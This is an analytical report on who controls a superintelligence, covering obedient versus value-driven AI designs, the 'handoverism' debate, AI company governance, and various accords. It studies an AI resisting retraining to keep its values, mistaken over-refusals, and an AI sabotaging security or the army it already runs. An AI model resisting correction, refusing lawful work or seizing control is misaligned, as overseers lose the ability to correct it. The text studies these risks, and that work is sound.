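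AI advice gives designers another kind of influence. In 2026, Forethought published proposals for AI tools that would help groups form accurate beliefs, and MacAskill's convention relies on AI to help delegates do in a month what might otherwise take years. But if most delegates consult the same two or three models, a bias in one of them could sway the whole convention. A commenter on Wei Dai's post observed that moral progress has come from many people with different blind spots correcting one another, and that a few very prolific AIs could dominate that exchange. Delegates could use models from competing developers and publish the advice they received, so that outsiders could look for errors the models share.

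Every designer influences the result, but some procedures make a designer's mistakes easier to correct. Yudkowsky's procedure could lead to a decision to abolish it, and MacAskill's temporary constitution would expire. Ord would prefer to have no formal design, though that leaves the most influence with whoever is already powerful. In each case the controller has to accept a decision they wouldn't have made themselves, and they can reverse it as long as they still command the superintelligence.

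## Whether AI systems should limit or replace the controller's judgement

The governance problem assumes that the superintelligence obeys its controller, so the controller can cancel any procedure for choosing well. Developers could instead train an AI to refuse some orders, or to act on its own values and treat the controller's wishes as one consideration among many.

### Three designs

Suppose a president tells the AI that runs the country's ministries to plan the cancellation of next year's election.

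A fully obedient AI writes whatever plan the president asks for, so the risk of bad use lies entirely with the president and anyone who takes the president's place by winning office, staging a coup or stealing the system. The people in charge can still order the AI to accept retraining if its original training leaves it with a bad habit, such as hiding its mistakes. But if training goes so wrong that the AI stops obeying, they face the takeover that alignment research tries to prevent.

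An AI that obeys a president except in listed cases might refuse to plan a coup but keep paying pensions. Part of the risk then lies with whoever writes the list of exceptions, and the president can still misuse the AI in any way the list doesn't cover. Training can also fail by making the AI too permissive or too strict. It might miss a coup carried out through a series of routine administrative requests, or block a court's lawful order to remove a governor because the order looks like a power grab.

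An AI that acts on its own values might refuse an order, warn the opposition, or organise the election itself. Nobody can misuse it just by giving it orders, so the risk comes from the values it learned and the people who chose them. A training mistake is most dangerous in this kind of AI, because an AI with the wrong values would have a reason to resist correction.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a controller will give a catastrophic order, and that an AI trained to refuse such orders does so 70% of the time (both figures are made up). The risk of catastrophic misuse is 20% with full obedience and 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% with refusals. An AI that acts on its own values is safer than the refusing one only if the chance that its values are catastrophically wrong is below 6%. This comparison leaves out the harm done by mistaken refusals and the chance that an AI only seems obedient.

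An AI's refusals help against a cruel ruler but hardly help when a kind controller accepts Earthly Utopia. Only an AI with its own values could reach a near-best future if its controller had no interest in one. That may be why the idea of building one keeps attracting people who know how dangerous it is.

A controller who can retrain the AI can also remove its refusals. If the AI resists retraining, it keeps its refusals along with any mistakes in them, and it is close to acting on its own values. Developers who want refusals therefore have to decide how far an AI may go to defend them.

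### What developers have written down

Anthropic wants its model Claude to obey instructions but refuse some requests, and for now it wants Claude to accept retraining even if that overrides the refusals. In *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith set out the character and conduct that the company is aiming for. They want Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", a line quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article from the California Law Review.

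Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic, because AI could replace the people who might otherwise refuse to help. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the winner to account, and whether the people involved are acting openly. Some rules allow no weighing. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reported that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity. But if Anthropic tries to correct Claude, Claude may only object, and may not lie, sabotage work or escape to prevent the correction. Anthropic can therefore retrain a Claude that refuses, and the rule against helping Anthropic seize power lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps it.

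OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, includes the principle that humanity should control how people use AI and how AI's behaviour is shaped. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. Anthropic tells its model to refuse such uses even if Anthropic asks, whereas OpenAI's promise is about what the company will permit. If OpenAI's own leaders broke that promise, someone else at the company would have to stop them.

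OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry applies to Anthropic too, since somebody there had to decide what counts as an illegitimate concentration of power. OpenAI still makes a moral judgement when it bans eroding civic participation, though that judgement covers fewer cases.

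Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object to the word "constitution", which they think hides who has power over the AI's behaviour. They have a point, because a political constitution binds the people who govern under it, while Anthropic wrote this one and can rewrite it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early to make the document difficult to amend, since it is at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions anyone has faced. But he notes that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of amending it. If a single executive could delete the clause about Anthropic, the clause would give little protection against that executive.

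A written rule also doesn't show what a model will do. Testing whether a model refuses when someone announces a coup would be easy, but a more informative test would split the coup into requests that each look lawful, divide them among copies of the model, and mix in similar requests that really are lawful.

Even a low rate of mistaken refusals matters, because lawful requests would far outnumber requests that help somebody seize power. Suppose a government's AI receives 10 million instructions a year, and 100 of them would help somebody seize power. If it refuses 99% of those 100 and wrongly refuses one in 1,000 of the rest, it will make 99 correct refusals and about 10,000 mistaken ones. Officials would soon treat refusals as a nuisance and ask for a way to override them, which a plotter could then use.

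### The dispute over "handoverism"

In late 2026 a public argument broke out over whether people in AI companies want AI systems to make the main decisions about how society is run. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI systems would come to make these decisions. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball meant that people think this is inevitable, not that they think it is good.

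Ball explained the mechanism in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views. Suppose a company's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and decide where to invest, all better than people could with AI's help. Human managers then only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If this happens across the economy, markets may come to serve machines as much as people, without anyone voting for it. This route to handover doesn't depend on a philosophical argument, and a controller who opposed handover on principle would still feel the economic pressure.

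Other people defend the idea, or are at least resigned to it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence exists and thought it much better than everybody dying. Teslo has estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. That figure is one observer's impression, and Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing the essay.

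Anthropic was named in the argument on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, cited people familiar with internal discussions who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also mentioned a slide from several years earlier that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and quoted several remarks by the company's head, Dario Amodei. In February he had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

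Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and saying that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He argues that people should reject autocracy even if it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, as its advocates have claimed for millennia. He doubts that claim, and says the same reasoning applies "word for word" to government by AI.

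He distinguished this from letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation is often good and will save many lives. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports his complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

The distinction accounts for the remark about life-critical cases, since an AI that performs surgery isn't governing anybody. It accounts less well for a passage in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei offered this as one possibility and said that the AI's standard could derive from human values, so the passage is weak evidence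 that he secretly favours handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, relies more on what other leaders at Anthropic have said.

#### Is there another plan?

On 4 December, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Amodei's reply matched his earlier public statements. His own complaint is that no laboratory has a workable alternative to handover. He thinks every other approach he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all.

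Mowshowitz discusses two researchers who oppose handover. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, disavows what Ball calls the silent consensus. Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks people should keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Under his plan, aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak believes that on the current path people will fail to do this and quickly lose control. His plan requires limiting the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz points out that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a limit.

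Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, starting with whether people can still monitor the model. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

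This is at least a plan, so Mowshowitz's phrase is too sweeping if he means that nobody has proposed anything, though it is more defensible if he means that nobody has shown how to make a proposal work. A limit on intelligence binds only the developers who accept it, and each of them gains by slightly exceeding it. It would also limit the advice a controller could get about what a near-best future is, though a controller who can't judge the advice may not lose much.

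Handover can also happen while people keep all the formal powers. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. It argues that people can't contain sufficiently capable systems, so deferring is one of the main strategies available. It would be safest to defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, and only if they aren't scheming and are good enough at the work.

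Someone could follow this strategy and still say that people make all the important decisions, because a committee signs each one. The discussion of Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) calls this handing off trust. The phrase is useful because it separates authority from understanding, and executives tend to answer questions about the two together. Amodei and Altman both say that people should keep the authority to decide, but it is much less clear whether people will understand what they are deciding.

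### The case for handing over

The simplest argument for handing control to AI is that it would make better decisions. According to Mills, supporters of this argument compare government to driving. They say that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer, and that refusing to give AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it prevents disasters better than any person can.

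The comparison with driving is limited because road deaths are easy to count and almost everyone agrees that fewer are better. There is no similar count for whether a society treats digital minds justly or uses distant galaxies well. The statistics that would justify handing over control may therefore never exist for the questions that matter most to a near-best future.

An essay from Forethought goes further, arguing that people should hand over control to AI systems that reflect on philosophy, because such systems would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe. In response to the worry that handover would disenfranchise people, the essay argues that without it, there is a real chance that society will seriously disenfranchise digital minds, who could far outnumber people. The essay lists giving AI systems basic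 political rights among the most promising methods, which sounds more like extending the vote than putting an all-powerful AI in charge.

If the AI reasons well about ethics, handing control to it avoids the main weakness of AI advice, which is that the controller can ignore it. It also prevents a human tyrant from commanding the superintelligence. But people have to choose which AI to trust before they know whether its moral reasoning is good, and whoever trains it has a last chance to insert their own preferences. A tyrant might therefore shape the AI's values during training, even if they can't give it orders afterwards.

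### The case against

Even if an AI would govern better than people, that alone wouldn't give it the right to govern. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know far better than you what you should eat, but can't order you to eat it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) draws on this argument and asks what would happen to the usual conditions for legitimate government if the governor were far more intelligent than the governed.

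Rost considers a case favourable to the AI. The AI is at least trying to do its job, and a constitution confines it to one task, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Elected governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it at regular intervals. Rost then tests whether the arrangement is legitimate, accountable, correctable, free of domination, limited in scope and resilient to failure. The arrangement fails at least four of these six tests in ways that better engineering alone wouldn't fix.

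#### Reasons nobody can follow

The test of legitimacy draws on John Rawls's idea that people who hold power must be able to justify it with reasons that citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes two ways an AI could fail this test. Its reasoning is *opaque* if people lack the tools to see it, and *incomprehensible* if they could see every step and still not follow it.

American courts have already faced the problem of software whose reasoning is hidden. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but required warnings about its limitations. COMPAS is a simple statistical model whose workings were hidden only because its maker claimed them as a trade secret, so disclosure would have solved the problem. Disclosure wouldn't help with reasoning that no human can follow. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be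 like that, because an AI limited to thoughts humans can understand would lose the advantage that made people want it to govern.

The last step of Rost's argument does not always follow, because people can often check an answer they could never have found. For example, someone who could not factor a large number can still confirm its prime factors by multiplying them. An AI might use incomprehensible reasoning to find a treaty that ends a war, then defend the treaty with reasons any diplomat can assess. Rost's argument is more convincing when there is nothing to check an answer against, as is often the case with questions of value.

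#### Checks that fail together

People can hold experts to account without matching their expertise, as they do with central banks. A bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, its officials testify before a legislature, and politicians choose its next governor. If the minutes are unhelpful, the testimony may still expose a mistake. Rost argues that all such checks depend on overseers who can judge performance for themselves, so a large enough gap in intelligence would weaken them all at once.

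Suppose each of three checks misses a serious abuse 20% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all fail together whenever the overseers can't understand what the AI is doing, and that happens 20% of the time, the chance is 20%. That is 25 times as high, even though each check is individually as reliable as before.

Judging the AI by its results has the same difficulty. Somebody has to choose measures of success and notice when a measure no longer reflects what people care about, and the AI may be the only one able to notice that.

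#### A kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. By this standard, people under a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would be unfree unless they could effectively contest its decisions. The remedy for domination by a human institution is to reform the institution, but Rost points out that there is nothing to reform when the domination comes from the gap in intelligence itself.

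A right to switch the AI off helps only if people can exercise it. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus took emergency powers in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Other Romans could have punished him if he had refused to step down. A superintelligence would have to accept limits that it could otherwise overcome, either because it wanted to or because its designers had made it unable to resist. No one has demonstrated a design that achieves this in a superintelligence. Rost leaves open the possibility that an AI might conclude for itself that keeping people's trust leads to better government.

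The AI's role would probably grow. Legislatures that saw it handle treaties well would vote to put it in charge of pandemic response. In an emergency, it might act first and get permission afterwards. Even if each extension were democratic, together they could leave elected governments with very little to do.

#### Would any superintelligence pass?

One objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theories that require citizens to understand and contest what their rulers do, so a superintelligence was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for human institutions, with central banks doing quite well on accountability and the Wisconsin program doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass them.

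A second, better reply is that better institutions, such as independent judges of the AI's mandate or several AI systems that check one another, may fix the failures of scope and resilience. Rost treats the failures on legitimacy and domination as questions that political theory has never had to answer, because rulers and subjects have always had roughly similar minds. Someone who cares only about outcomes can reject Pettit's idea of freedom, but still needs a way to find out whether the outcomes are good.

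#### Losing the ability to take power back

People who only review an AI's decisions may lose the ability to judge them over time. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people learn to judge difficult work by doing it, and that they hand over the hardest and most expensive decisions first, which are the ones that taught them most. The decline would be hard to see, because a reviewer can sound competent for years after losing the ability to do the work. If the handover went well, the decline could be worse, because no failure would force anyone to practise.

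Giving AI systems power voluntarily also makes any later rebellion easier. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith doesn't count a voluntary transfer as a loss of control, but observes that an AI can sabotage a laboratory's security more easily if it already does most of the security work. Similarly, an AI that already runs the army doesn't have to defeat it in order to rebel. If people can't verify an AI's values, giving it control of the courts and the police removes most of their means of correcting a mistake.

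All of these objections also apply to a human dictator, so rejecting handover doesn't by itself make anyone's rule legitimate. It leaves power with whoever has it now. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes this point against Amodei, arguing that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such AI, and that nobody has voted on that. Amodei has suggested that representative governments could have a say in Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do it today because legislatures are so slow. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he feared a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which he said would be "the work of years".

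## Institutions that bind the controller, proposed and in place

As of December 2026, no group of elected governments yet oversees an AI company in the way Amodei described. The people who run the leading companies are constrained mainly by their own boards and voluntary promises. They must also obey the United States government, whose order led one company to withdraw two models the same day.

### Who can dismiss the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic

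Sam Altman answers to the board of OpenAI Group, the business that builds and sells OpenAI's models. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls that business, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog that follows the company's restructuring, reports that only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors and that it can also remove them. The watchdog reported earlier that the Foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions, which let it halt the release of a model.

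If the OpenAI Foundation wanted to remove Altman, it could replace the company's directors until a majority would vote him out. But some people sit on both boards. The Foundation announced, for example, that it had appointed David Vélez, chief executive of Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of BNY, to both. A director who has backed a decision at the company may be reluctant to overrule it at the Foundation.

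OpenAI's history also suggests that a legal power to dismiss someone can be hard to use. In November 2023, the charity's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he had his job back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. If AI systems did the staff's work, a threat to resign would no longer protect or restrain a chief executive, and if the systems obeyed Altman, he could perhaps ignore the board.

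The attorneys general of California and Delaware can check the OpenAI Foundation from outside. They reviewed the restructuring for about a year, and the Foundation says it made commitments to them. They can go to court if a charity abandons its purpose. However, OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* gives the Foundation's purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A board could accept Earthly Utopia and sincerely believe it had fulfilled that purpose.

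Anthropic divides power between its founders and a trust. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe the five classes of share set out in its filings.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% on general matters |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% on general matters |
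| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none |

Each founder gets one vote on how to use the Class F share. If a simple majority decides, four founders can settle any general matter, however many shares the public buys.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic says that directors appointed by the Trust now hold most of the board seats. The Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but it can replace directors until the board is willing to dismiss him. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, so the public has no vote on who they are.

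In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can still overrule the Trust if employees vote with them. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq also doesn't require Anthropic to have an independent committee for nominating directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

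Once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Companies have long used staggered terms to defend against hostile takeovers, because a buyer who can replace only a third of the directors each year needs two elections to win a majority. The same delay would apply to anyone trying to vote out a bad board.

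### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will also check the monitoring, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

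At a White House meeting in December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have board committees review compliance by the same date.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The Accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the signatories accept that a law may make sense later, and a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4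 October.

For the governance problem, the accord's wording matters more than its lack of penalties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the promise of controls to ensure that each company's technology "behaves as intended". That is close to this report's narrow definition of alignment. If a chief executive had a model gather compromising material on every member of Congress, and the model used only the systems he had told it to use, an auditor who checked only whether the model had behaved as intended would find nothing wrong.

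The board committee might notice, since its members can ask questions the Accord doesn't require. But they would be judging the person who runs their company, using information his staff had prepared.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and AI companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they promised that governments, developers and researchers would build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents.

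Two of the promises could affect a controller directly. Developers will set up ways to interrupt their models, and governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers. Many plans to misuse a superintelligence would need at least a few employees to stay silent, so a safe way to report the plan could matter more than another evaluation. This protection would weaken as fewer employees know about the plan.

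Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gives no timetable and no sanctions. The list of signatories is a bigger limitation. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, so the call covers two of the most likely controllers of a superintelligence, but not the United States or China, the states best placed to command such controllers.

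### When a government overruled a company

The United States had already shown that it could override an AI company without a new agreement. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone that day.

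National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official, as well as Anthropic, confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The article calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government ordered the suspension only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic chose to comply by withdrawing the models for everyone.

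The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the company replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

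In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair, transparent legal process based on technical facts, but that this order didn't meet that standard. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for vetting models before release.

The department had lifted the controls by 1 July, when Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that Anthropic still didn't know why the department had imposed them. Zafar also notes that the restrictions followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This sequence doesn't show that the two were connected, but without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials were responding to a flaw in a model or to a dispute with Anthropic.

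For about two and a half weeks, the government could overrule the company on who could use the models. It could block access, but it didn't gain the power to tell the models what to do. A state that wanted to become the controller would have to seize the weights or give orders to the staff who run the machines. A company with a superintelligence might be able to resist an order, or talk officials out of sending it, in ways that Anthropic could not.

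### Amodei's proposals and the training delay

On 30 November, Amodei proposed replacing this kind of improvised veto with a law. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine the model, and the authorities could block its release. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access much like an employee's.

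A further rule would limit how fast AI can improve AI by requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. If an intelligence explosion ran through six generations of models (an illustrative number), the waits would add at most 12 to 18 months, and less if people or older models kept working in the meantime. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait, which would add at most 12 weeks over the same six generations.

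The law would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this substantial, because American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But a delay that erases much of one company's lead may hardly slow the field, because its rivals carry on.

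The delay may still help if the company uses it to protect the model's weights, since a thief who copied them could become a second controller. But Amodei himself argues that voluntary steps by individual companies aren't enough.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the wider strategy of setting a good example while staying at the front. He thinks it encourages other companies to copy Anthropic's speed as well as its caution, and that a company could set the same example from second place. He also sees a commercial obstacle in Anthropic's share prospectus, where the company told investors that having AI help build better AI was central to its business and that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Amodei wants a legal waiting period because it would apply to all the companies at once.

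Critics fear that the rules would mostly protect companies already large enough to afford to comply. Even if the rules worked perfectly, they would control when a superintelligence arrived and how safe it was, but its owner could still use it for anything not dangerous enough to block.

### Standards for a superintelligence policy

Some proposals start from superintelligence itself. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn list what any policy for superintelligence should achieve, whatever the values of the person judging it, but they don't design an institution. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives people with different starting points a direction to move in rather than a single destination.

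They sort the desiderata under four headings:

| Heading | What a good policy would do |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Develop AI without needless delay, make it safe, avoid dangerous turbulence, and be able to stabilise the world if coordination is failing |
| Allocation | Give everyone some of the benefits, be generous towards many different values, and avoid sudden upsets in who has what |
| Population | Prevent the mistreatment of digital minds, and manage how many there are |
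| Process | Think from first principles with technical understanding, act fast when necessary, and adapt |

The argument for universal benefit is that everyone shares the risk. A farmer in Malawi could die in a catastrophe that began in a Californian data centre, and nobody asked for her consent, so she has a claim to some of the gains.

The argument for generosity relies on how much there is to share. Many people want things that modest resources could fully provide. Giving a whole galaxy to each of a thousand cultures or religions would take only one 20-millionth of the galaxies within reach. A controller who cared about the total would lose almost nothing by doing this, and might gain a thousand allies.

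Digital minds could copy themselves very quickly. If one mind made a copy every day, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 8 billion of them after 33 days. A society that gives everyone a vote, a basic income and the freedom to reproduce would then have to give up at least one of these.

The paper leaves most practical questions to others. It doesn't specify who would vote. It says that everyone should benefit to some extent and that somebody should be able to stop a slide into disaster, but it doesn't say who. The main objection is that the desiderata can conflict. A body quick enough to halt a dangerous project overnight may be too powerful for anybody to correct, and the list doesn't show how to weigh speed against safety from tyranny. Still, the list requires much more than any institution now in place, since a controller could obey the White House Accord perfectly and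 fail every item on the list.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI under safety laws set by their host government. Anyone in the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares. International agreements would strengthen the investors' property rights so that they could trust the host country not to take the profits once the technology worked.

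Shareholders would vote in proportion to their shares, within the rules of the company's charter. They would also receive the profits left after the host government's taxes. The host government could stop the project through regulation, and the board could stop it as it can any other business.

Bostrom argues that this would include more people than a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project, and that governments would find it much easier to set up than international laboratories, since stock markets and company law already exist. That ease matters a lot if superintelligence is only a few years away. A foreign power with a large stake in the leading company also has less reason to sabotage it.

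An obvious objection is that votes would follow wealth. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimates that the poorer half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth. If people bought shares in proportion to their wealth, those four billion people would have about 2% of the votes. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, but the richest governments mostly have the richest citizens.

A more serious objection is that the host state could change the rules. The June directive did so on a small scale when it cut off every foreign user of two models on a Friday evening, without published reasons, though it left foreign investors' financial rights alone. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably be just as quick to stop paying those investors dividends.

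Since Anthropic's public listing, investors can buy a share of its profits, but they can't buy control because of the founders' 50.1%. Anyone who thinks a few committed people will make better choices than the stock market may welcome this. But under this arrangement, global investment can spread the wealth from AI widely while a handful of people still decide what the AI does.

### An Intelsat for AI

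MacAskill cites the temporary agreements of Intelsat, a satellite project, as a precedent for expiry dates. Intelsat could also be a model for sharing control between states. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that it is a closer analogue for AGI than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mostly for commerce rather than for war or pure science.

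Members of Intelsat paid for the satellites and received votes and income in proportion. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the American member, a private company called Comsat, began with 61% of the votes. New members could dilute this, but their combined share couldn't exceed 17%, so Comsat's could never fall below 0.83 × 61%, or about 50.6%.

Comsat still couldn't act alone on important questions, because a proposal needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own votes. Its partners held 39 points at the start, so they could block a decision by withholding more than 26.5. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 went further by capping each member at 40% of the votes.

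An AI project with rules like these would give every large member some power to stop it, and the United States a veto. That could prevent one president from using a superintelligence against the other members. It would do less to protect people from their own governments, because states would hold the votes.

The hardest question is why the leader would share. The United States had a strong reason to share satellite communications in 1964, since a satellite call is useless without a ground station at the other end. The leader wouldn't need a foreign partner to use a superintelligence. But for now, the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, which gives other countries bargaining power. They may lose it once AI can design replacements, so this agreement, too, is easier to reach before an intelligence explosion than after.

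Countries left outside might also build a rival. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a separate organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two blocs racing to build superintelligence might not coexist as peacefully as two satellite networks could.

The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) supports a different kind of joint project, in which mid-sized economies would build frontier models together to avoid depending on others. This would give more countries a say over some powerful AI, but it would also add another controller to the race without binding the existing ones.

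### Prohibition

The governance problem doesn't arise if nobody builds a superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, and Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also reports that some safety experts think Amodei's rules would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

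Other supporters want a ban that could end. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the research group AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China cooperate to pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan's picture of selfless world leaders to a fairy tale, but points out that existing AI could support years of economic growth during a pause.

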